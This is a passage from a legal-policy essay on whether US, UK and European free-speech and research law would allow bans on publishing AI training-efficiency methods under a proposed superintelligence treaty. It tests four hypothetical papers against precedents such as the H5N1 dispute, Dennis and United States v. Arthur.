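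One Strasbourg case concerns a scientist more directly. Hans Ulrich Hertel claimed, after a small experiment, that microwaved food was dangerous. A trade association for electrical appliances sued him, and Swiss courts forbade him to repeat the claim. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the Strasbourg court held that the ban violated Article 10, largely because it censored his part in a public debate about health. The researcher could cite *Hertel*, but it would not help her much. A government would silence her because her method works, which is a different reason from Switzerland's concern that Hertel's claim might be wrong and would hurt oven sales.

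EU law adds the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 protects expression, and Article 13 says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", though the official explanations to the Charter allow the same limits as Article 10 of the Convention. Article 52 requires any limit to be proportionate and to respect the essence of the right. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 13 when it ruled against the Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University out of Budapest, and it treated the freedom to distribute knowledge as part of academic freedom. The Charter binds EU institutions, and it binds national governments when they carry out EU law, as the Dutch government did when it demanded the licence.

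### How a ban on AI methods would fare

Suppose Britain made it a crime to publish, without a licence, any method that at least halves the compute needed to train a frontier model. The government could easily show a legitimate aim. It is less certain that researchers could foresee what the law covers, since someone who has run only small experiments may not know whether her method would meet the threshold at full scale. The coverage of the broader ban described in the draft treaty's commentary would be much harder to foresee.

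Most of the argument would be about proportionality. British judges ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefits justify the burden on the person affected. The researcher would argue that suppressing her paper would gain a few months at most, and that caps on training runs would be less intrusive. If a laboratory in China or California had already published something similar, she would have a very strong case under *Spycatcher*.

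The government would do better with a narrow law that provided quick licensing and review by a judge, and with evidence that builders depended on published methods. It would then have a real chance at the European Court of Human Rights, and a better one than in the US Supreme Court. Long prison sentences for an author who had no harmful purpose would reduce that chance considerably. This is a forecast, because the European court has no close precedent on a correct but dangerous scientific method.

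British law punishes the distribution of some instructions that American law would probably protect. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who distributes a publication useful to terrorists can go to prison for being merely reckless about whether it will help them. In 2011 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of Terence Brown, who had sold disks of such material for profit, and rejected his free-speech argument. But the offence requires that at least some readers would understand the material to be included wholly or mainly to help terrorists, so a similar AI law would not cover a paper addressed to people who want better medicine.

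The UK's Export Control Act 2002 is more protective of science. It bars ministers from regulating communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or the making of information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. Ministers who wanted a Dutch-style licence for AI papers would have to meet that test or get a new statute, such as a stronger version of the superintelligence bill introduced by Alex Sobel.

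Winning on human rights grounds might not free a British defendant. Judges must try to interpret a statute to fit the Convention, but if they can't, they may only declare it incompatible, and the statute stays in force until it is changed. The defendant would then have to take her case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In the EU, the Court of Justice can annul an EU law that violates the Charter, and national judges must set aside a national law that conflicts with the Charter in areas governed by EU law. Current EU policy also leans against criminalizing research, since the AI Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

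The Dutch government could only grant or refuse the licence, so Enemark looks for a measure between censorship and full publication. He proposes a permit for targeted export, which would let the scientist send the complete findings to named recipients with a genuine need for them. This would interfere less with research than a refusal, but would do less for the scientist's career than a paper in *Science*.

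The proposal suits bird flu better than AI. Many people who needed Fouchier's details worked in disease surveillance or on vaccines and had no reason to spread the virus. Engineers at frontier laboratories have the most use for a cheaper training method, and they are also the people most able to build a superintelligence. A list of recipients might help with safety research if officials could find safety researchers who didn't work for those laboratories.

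### Reviewing grants instead of papers

In response to the dispute, the American government began to review research proposals before paying for them. It did not give the advisory board power over journals. A policy of March 2012 required agencies to look for risky experiments with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and under it they would have identified the H5N1 work at the proposal stage. A stricter framework for certain H5N1 experiments followed in 2013.

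Epstein finds the same structure in the later rules on potential pandemic viruses. Research that fits a given description triggers a review, the proposal must satisfy a list of principles, and officials above the funding agency decide whether it may go ahead. In his view, the most important principle in the early versions was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. Otherwise the experiment might create the only source of the disease it was meant to prevent. He criticizes the 2024 policy for dropping this principle.

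Accidents strengthened the case for controls on experiments. After safety lapses at government laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for some research that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. The debate had begun with the fear that a terrorist would read a paper, but concern shifted toward a virus escaping from a laboratory, which withholding a paper does little to prevent.

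In May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new policy within 120 days (Executive Order 14292). The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The new policy appeared on July 28, 2026.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and restricts some international projects. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it replaces a framework built around a limited list of pathogens with one based on judging the research's potential consequences. Institutions that receive federal life-science money also take on review, certification, monitoring and reporting duties, according to Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function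 research*. The order itself allows the government to bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The policy covers AI only as it relates to biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will convene a group to monitor such work, including biological research done entirely on computers, but that the policy does not call for banning AI in hazardous projects.

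Under a similar system for AI, predicting which proposals matter would be hard. The 2024 biology policy relied on what relevant experts would expect to happen with "a non-trivial likelihood". Van der Bruggen recalled that Fouchier and his colleagues were surprised by their own result. The Transformer's importance was no easier to predict. Van der Bruggen and other advisers to the Dutch government had recommended a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult at the start of a project and during it. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, preferring to use its own export-control and biosecurity offices.

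### Why withholding money raises fewer objections

A scientist who is refused a grant can still do the research with other funding and publish the results. Neither the Constitution nor Article 10 gives anyone a right to a research grant. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, reasoning that the government may fund one activity without funding another. If the government declines to fund work on cheaper AI training, the researcher has no publication ban to challenge in court.

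Officials lose much of this advantage if they fund the work and then try to control the paper. In a 1991 case brought by Stanford University, a federal judge in Washington struck down a clause in an NIH contract for artificial-heart research that required the scientists to get government approval before publishing preliminary findings. He found it too vague and too close to a prior restraint. In *Rust* itself, the Supreme Court had warned that universities are a traditional home of free expression, where the government's power to control speech through funding is limited.

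The government also cannot use a grant to control what the recipient says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. An agency could therefore attach safety conditions to a project it funds much more easily than require a university to suppress every paper on AI training in return for a physics grant.

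American funding can influence research abroad. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the NIH required foreign laboratories in its influenza network to follow its policies and the relevant American regulations. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam was therefore subject to American conditions as well as Dutch law.

The threat of losing grants has much less influence over a company that does not need the money. Epstein stresses that even the 2024 policy covered only government-funded research, and that extending it to private work would require new regulations or a new law. To address this gap, the 2025 order called for a separate strategy on research without federal funding. The gap is wider in AI because investors and customers fund the largest laboratories. Withdrawing grants would first affect university researchers, who are among the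 people least able to build a superintelligence.

Even she might manage without a grant by renting the few chips her experiments need. A company could also hire her and keep her method secret. The method would then help a frontier laboratory, but other academics could not use or examine it.

As a customer, the government has some influence over AI companies because it could refuse to buy from a laboratory that ignored its safety rules. That would matter most to companies with large government contracts. The rules would have to cover how companies build and test models, rather than what they publish, because the leading laboratories already keep many of their best methods secret.

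## Four AI papers tested against the precedents

The same laws would treat other kinds of AI research differently from a cheaper training method. Suppose four university researchers each post a paper online. All of them hope to do good, and none knows of anyone who plans to build a superintelligence.

- The scaling-law paper contains no code. Its author fitted a formula to training results that other people had already published. Developers who follow it can divide their budgets better and save about 20 percent of their compute.
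- The recipe paper comes with working code. In the author's tests, the largest of which used 2 × 10^22 operations, it cut training compute fivefold.
- The home-computer paper explains how to train one model on hundreds of ordinary PCs in different places. It doesn't make models better or cheaper, but people who use it don't need a data centre.
- The safety paper describes a way to train models to notice and admit their own mistakes. The models mislead people less often, and they can also complete much longer programming tasks.

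If training efficiency triples each year, the recipe is worth about 18 months of ordinary progress and the scaling law about two and a half months.

This section assumes that large unauthorized training runs are already illegal and that the government adds one of five laws modelled on the precedents. A secrecy law makes restricted methods secret as soon as someone works them out, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear bomb designs. A licensing law requires approval before publication. A knowing-aid law copies the federal ban on bomb instructions. An advice law prohibits coordinated help to laboratories on a government list. An experiment law prohibits unapproved tests of restricted methods but lets anyone publish. Where a law needs a definition of restricted research, it uses the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's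 November draft.

| Law | Scaling law | Recipe with code | Home-computer training | Safety technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Unclear | Crime to post | Crime to post | Probably a crime to post |
| Licensing | Unclear | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Probably needs a licence |
| Knowing aid | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful to post, risky to explain to builders |
| Advice | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful to post, a crime to explain to a listed laboratory |
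| Experiment | Lawful | Lawful to post, a crime to test | Lawful to post, a crime to test | Lawful to post, probably a crime to test |

Only the secrecy and licensing laws stop people from posting papers, and they are the hardest to defend in an American court.

### The hard cases

The scaling-law paper is difficult to classify because a 20 percent saving is modest, and a formula that predicts results is arguably not a training method. But Chinchilla's main contribution was also a ratio, and at large budgets it improved results as much as several times the compute would have. If the new formula turned out to save more at a larger scale, the paper might become restricted after its author had posted it. She also worked entirely from published results, so the government would have to argue, as it did against *The Progressive*, that a person can create a secret by combining public facts.

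A licensing official can see the recipe's fivefold saving in the manuscript, but can't tell from it whether the recipe would save a frontier laboratory 80 percent of its compute or nothing. Scher cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. The surest way to find out is to train a very large model with the recipe, which is what the government is trying to prevent. A cautious agency would probably refuse anything that looked good in small tests, including many methods that don't work at scale.

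The draft treaty's chip rules might make an experiment law unnecessary for the home-computer paper. They count chips as a single cluster if their owners have "networked" them "to perform workloads together," wherever the chips are. MIRI estimates that a home PC is equivalent to a tenth to a third of an H100, so a test on 200 PCs would use the equivalent of 20 to 67 H100s, above the limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster. An American court would probably treat this limit as an ordinary hardware rule. But the researcher could stay under it by putting eight chips in one room and slowing the connections between them to imitate the internet.

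The safety paper raises a different problem. Its author wants frontier laboratories to use her technique because they have the most dangerous models, so she is more likely than the other three authors to answer engineers' questions and visit their offices. Suppose an engineer tells her that his company is secretly running an illegal training job, and she explains how to make the model more honest. She is trying to reduce the danger, but she also knows what he intends to do with her help.

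A recent decision suggests she could go to prison for this under a knowing-aid law. In *United States v. Arthur* (December 2025), the Fourth Circuit upheld the part of the federal bomb-instruction law that requires only knowledge. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025), the defendant had trained an FBI informant who said he was preparing for federal agents to return to his house. Judge Steven Agee held for the majority that the training was an integral part of the informant's intended crime, whether or not the defendant shared his purpose.

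Judge Roger Gregory dissented. He imagined a professor who is about to lecture on the physics of combustion when he gets a letter from someone who plans to attend and misuse the information. Gregory thought the professor might be guilty if he gave the lecture, and that others would avoid the subject to be safe. In his view, the law punishes speakers for what their listeners intend. The safety researcher is in much the same position.

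Two parts of Agee's opinion would help AI researchers. He thought the knowledge offence concerned information given to "some specified person(s), rather than just sent out into the ether," and that the speaker must have the knowledge when she teaches. On his reading, a researcher who learns about a dangerous reader a month after posting her paper has not committed this offence.

Agee also reasoned that, without the instructions, the other person would lack the means to commit the crime. That is true of only some AI research. A company with enough chips for an illegal run can carry it out without the safety technique. But a company with only a fifth of the chips it needs might be unable to do so without the recipe.

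### What the precedents share

Governments have had the most success in restricting information that was specific, could cause harm in a few more steps, went to an identifiable person or served an identifiable crime, and was not yet public. Few of the precedents had all four features. The instructions in *Arthur* were specific and went to a known person with a violent plan, but similar information was available in books. Morland's article was specific and arguably revealed something new, but a reader would still have needed a large industry to build the bomb.

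The precedents differ on how much each feature matters. The Strasbourg court ruled against the later ban on *Spycatcher* because the book had already been published, but earlier publication is no defence under the American law on bomb instructions. The recipient was decisive in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, where the advice was harmless, while the Atomic Energy Act can apply even if a physicist shows a weapon design to a trusted friend. The Dutch court treated the novelty of Fouchier's results as a reason to require a licence, whereas American export rules would have exempted them because he intended to publish them.

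The recipe is specific and new, but turning it into a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of work. The home-computer paper is also specific and new, and it would be especially useful to people who want to avoid inspectors. The scaling law is the weakest candidate for control because it is a modest improvement drawn from public facts. None of the four authors has chosen a recipient or knows of a planned crime, so the government would have to persuade a court that neither is required when the possible harm is large enough.

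### Learned Hand's formula

Several people have proposed an exception for extreme harm. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh (2004) asked whether the First Amendment should have a new exception for speech that gives criminals useful information. He said the Supreme Court had never squarely confronted this general question. According to a passage a reader quoted on Schneier on Security (2005), his draft suggested protecting such speech except in three cases: when speakers tell a few people something they know those people will probably use for a crime, when the speech has almost no lawful value, and when the information can do harm as grave as a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses.

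Human extinction would be worse than either of Volokh's examples. But almost anything can contribute to a catastrophe, so a court would need to know how likely the harm must be.

Judge Learned Hand gave an answer in 1950, in the case of eleven American Communist Party leaders whom a jury had convicted under the Smith Act of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. At the time, the government could generally punish such advocacy only if it created a "clear and present danger." As the Free Speech Center explains, people often took "present" to mean imminent, and few if any Communist sympathizers were calling for immediate violence.

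According to the Free Speech Center, Hand asked how long a government that had discovered a conspiracy would have to wait before the danger was present. He answered that courts must decide whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies restricting speech as far as necessary to avoid the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions six to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and four of the six justices in the majority adopted Hand's formula.

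The defendants argued that conspiring to advocate something was only preparation. Chief Justice Fred Vinson answered that the conspiracy itself created the danger, and that the government didn't have to "wait until the catalyst is added." His answer seems to support punishing researchers who prepare the way for superintelligence, but he also held that the government had to prove the defendants intended to overthrow it. He described the Smith Act as aimed at "advocacy, not discussion," and approved the trial judge's instruction that a university could lawfully teach the theories in the defendants' books. Even in 1951, the decision would have done little to help the government prosecute researchers who had no criminal purpose.

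### The formula applied to one paper

Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, later wrote a version of Hand's formula as an inequality. The government may restrict speech if

V + E < P × L ÷ (1 + i)^n

where V is the value of the lost speech, E is the cost of legal mistakes, P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the harm, i is a yearly discount rate and n is the number of years before the harm occurs.

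To apply this to the recipe, suppose the danger from illegal superintelligence lasts 20 years, after which safety researchers have solved the problem. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction during that time, with the risk spread evenly. The recipe is worth 18 months of progress, but somebody else might soon find it, so assume that publishing it brings dangerous systems only three months closer. Publication then adds three months of risk:

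P = 0.10 × (0.25 ÷ 20) = 0.00125

P × L = 0.00125 × 8 billion = 10 million lives

A judge must count only the risk that this paper adds. If he multiplied eight billion lives by the whole 10 percent, he would blame the author for 800 million expected deaths, 80 times the correct number.

A sceptic might think that the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent and that the paper speeds up progress by one week. The calculation then gives an added risk of about one in a million and an expected loss of about 7,700 lives.

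Suppose the cheaper training method led to medical discoveries that saved 50,000 lives. The sceptic would then allow publication, while for the person who started with 10 percent, the balance would still favour a ban by 200 to one. Their disagreement comes entirely from numbers that neither can measure. A trial would not help much, since no witness could show whether the right figure was 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

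Remote harms also count for nearly as much as immediate ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 10 million lives would count as about 7.4 million if the harm were ten years away. Under the imminence rule that American courts use today, the speaker would normally win because of that delay.

### Why courts moved away from the formula

The Supreme Court didn't do this kind of arithmetic in *Dennis*. Just before adopting Hand's formula, Vinson rejected the idea that "success or probability of success is the criterion." He thought even a hopeless rebellion would do enough damage to justify Congress in preventing it. That reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a failed attempt to build superintelligence may waste electricity and do no other harm. Vinson also held that the judge, not the jury, should decide whether the danger was great enough, so in a case about the recipe, one judge could end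 up choosing which estimate of the probability of human extinction to use.

The formula was controversial from the start. Fornieri, in *Dennis v. United States*, places Vinson's version between the clear-and-present-danger test and an older test that let governments punish speech for its tendency to cause harm. He also notes that Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas dissented, warning against giving up essential freedom in a panic.

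In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court made Smith Act prosecutions much harder by distinguishing advocacy of action from the teaching of abstract doctrine. *Brandenburg* then set today's strict imminence test. The Court never formally overruled *Dennis*, and it used Hand's wording in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) when it struck down an order limiting news coverage of a murder case. But in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it refused to create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the speech's value against its harm to society, and called that approach "startling and dangerous."

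The formula is also suspect for a more practical reason. An essay excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reviews the main cases on speech crimes and finds that in every one except *Dennis*, the speech clearly caused serious harm or had an obvious potential to do so. If that is right, the Court used the size of the feared harm to make up for weak evidence in the case where it most needed better evidence. The essay also objects to governments avoiding free-speech protections by charging the same words as a different crime, and that objection would apply equally to calling publication "preparation."

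Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can fairly complain that free-speech law works differently from American regulation, where regulators normally have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. Sunstein (2016), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, remarks that the difference is not simple to explain in principle. Part of the usual explanation is that when a harm is not imminent, other people have time to argue against the speaker or call the police. That works reasonably well against a revolutionary pamphlet, but nobody can refute a training method that works, and the police may never notice a small group using it.

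Extinction also differs from revolution because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, as with the nuclear war that Judge Warren feared. Vinson said that a society that cannot protect its structure cannot protect any lesser value, and this is more clearly true of extinction than of a change of government.

These are good reasons to relax the requirement that harm be imminent, but the government would still need to prove that a particular paper matters. A court could ask it to demonstrate the paper's effect before considering how terrible the outcome might be. The recipe might pass that test if its saving held up in larger runs, but the scaling law probably would not.

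Even that limited exception would be risky. Volokh warns in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* that, because lawyers argue from precedent and analogy, each new exception makes broader ones easier to defend. If courts accepted a small chance of extinction as grounds for punishing the publication of AI papers, a later government could make the same argument about virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. Volokh still accepts that some dangers may be pressing enough to justify that risk.

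### The narrowest offence that might survive

Congress would have a better chance in court if it left public science alone and punished deliberate help with a particular crime. It could write the offence like this:

*A person commits an offence if she discloses a listed, unpublished training method (a) to a specific person, knowing that he intends to use it in a prohibited training run, or (b) to anyone, with the purpose that somebody use it in such a run. She commits no offence if her purpose is to make an AI system safer.*

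The crime she must know about is a training run of more than 10^25 operations without permission, not Sanders and Casar's vaguer act of developing or deploying superintelligence.

Congress would approve the list of restricted methods itself. An entry might cover methods that at least halve the compute needed to reach a specified score on a specified test, at a stated scale. This wording avoids terms like "dramatically," and experts for both sides could run the test. New entries would apply only to later disclosures and would expire after two years unless Congress renewed them.

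The law would exempt methods that are already public, because silencing one more speaker wouldn't keep them from anyone. Gregory made a similar point in *Arthur* about facts that people can easily find elsewhere. Someone could easily exploit this exemption by posting a method and immediately sending the link to a builder, so the law would have to treat the two acts as one disclosure.

*Arthur* directly supports the knowledge provision, though it comes from only one divided appeals court. If the Supreme Court preferred Gregory's view, the government would have to prove that the researcher *wanted* to help the illegal run. The purpose provision is less secure because it covers publication to the whole world. Agee thought the bomb law's similar provision was better suited to wide distribution, but he didn't need to decide whether it was constitutional. Congress should therefore write the two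 provisions so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

The safety exemption would protect the researcher who explained her technique to the engineer. It would depend on her purpose, and prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it didn't apply. An exemption for *important* safety research would be worse, because a judge would have to rank scientific work by its value. In his draft, Volokh finds the Supreme Court's attempts to separate speech on public concerns from speech on private matters confusing. He argues that decisions about what *ought* to concern the public usually depend on a judge's moral and political views.

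Finally, a researcher could ask the government whether the list covers her method. The agency would have 14 days to clear it or ask a judge for a ruling, and the judge would have another 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, and if it missed a deadline, she could disclose the method without risk of prosecution. She could also publish without asking, so this would not be a licence.

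The offence would cover none of the four papers as posted. It also would not cover a researcher who recklessly ignored the chance that builders would use her work, or a company that invented a method and told nobody. It would do nothing to stop others from rediscovering a method independently.

It also would not stop an AI system from finding a method by itself. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect. He notes that closely monitoring these systems would raise fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people.

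Consultants and company insiders would be the most likely to break this law, and many of them would already be accomplices under ordinary criminal law. The new offence would also let prosecutors act before the illegal run began and convict someone who helped for money without caring whether the run succeeded.

### Safety research and a weakening cap

Supporters of a research ban would object that this offence is too narrow to keep a compute cap effective. A government might impose a halt to give safety researchers more time, then lose much of it because other researchers kept publishing ways to do more under the cap.

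With the recipe, an owner could use the sixteen H100s allowed without monitoring to match a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about five months instead of two years.

But a ban broad enough to cover the recipe would probably also cover the safety paper. Scher expects criminalization to end most work on frontier AI. Safety researchers use many of the same methods and generally obey the law, so a lot of their work could disappear too. Some would give up legal projects because they couldn't tell in advance whether a technique would also make models more capable.

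The earlier calculation can be extended to this trade-off. Let R be the total chance of extinction during the halt and T its length in years. If a safety paper brings dangerous systems closer by d years but also removes a fraction s of the risk, publishing it changes the risk by roughly

R × (d ÷ T − s)

Publication makes people safer if s, the share of the risk that the technique removes, is larger than d ÷ T, the time by which the paper speeds up progress divided by the length of the halt. A paper that speeds up progress by one month during a 20-year halt is therefore worth publishing if its technique removes more than 1/240 of the risk, or about 0.4 percent.

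R doesn't affect the break-even point, so people who disagree sharply about how likely extinction is should still agree about whether to publish the safety paper, provided they agree about its effects. The length of the halt matters much more. To break even in a five-year halt, the technique would have to remove about 1.7 percent of the risk. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, which strengthens the case for publishing safety work.

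The calculation is much less favorable to the recipe, which speeds up progress without making models safer. Its author would have to rely on its other benefits, such as cheaper medical research.

A government could also protect the cap without restricting either paper by relying on the draft treaty's list of approved methods. Scher thinks code inspections on monitored chips would cover all the largest data centres under most plausible rules. A company could then read the recipe but not use it in those data centres. The inspectors could still approve the safety technique if they thought its benefits were worth the extra capability.

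Secret clusters would remain, and Scher considers them the hardest problem for any research ban. Their owners could use the recipe as soon as it appeared. Scher expects academics with few resources to progress slowly or through a new approach, if at all. A publication ban would therefore be useful mainly for keeping academics' work from secret builders, who might also find good methods on their own.

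Scher also proposes that researchers in high-risk fields register their plans before they start. This would let a safety researcher find out early whether the government objected, but Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The researcher might register a project on honesty and discover only at the end that her models had also become much better at programming. Under a secrecy law without a safety exemption, she could then go to prison for telling other safety researchers how she did it.
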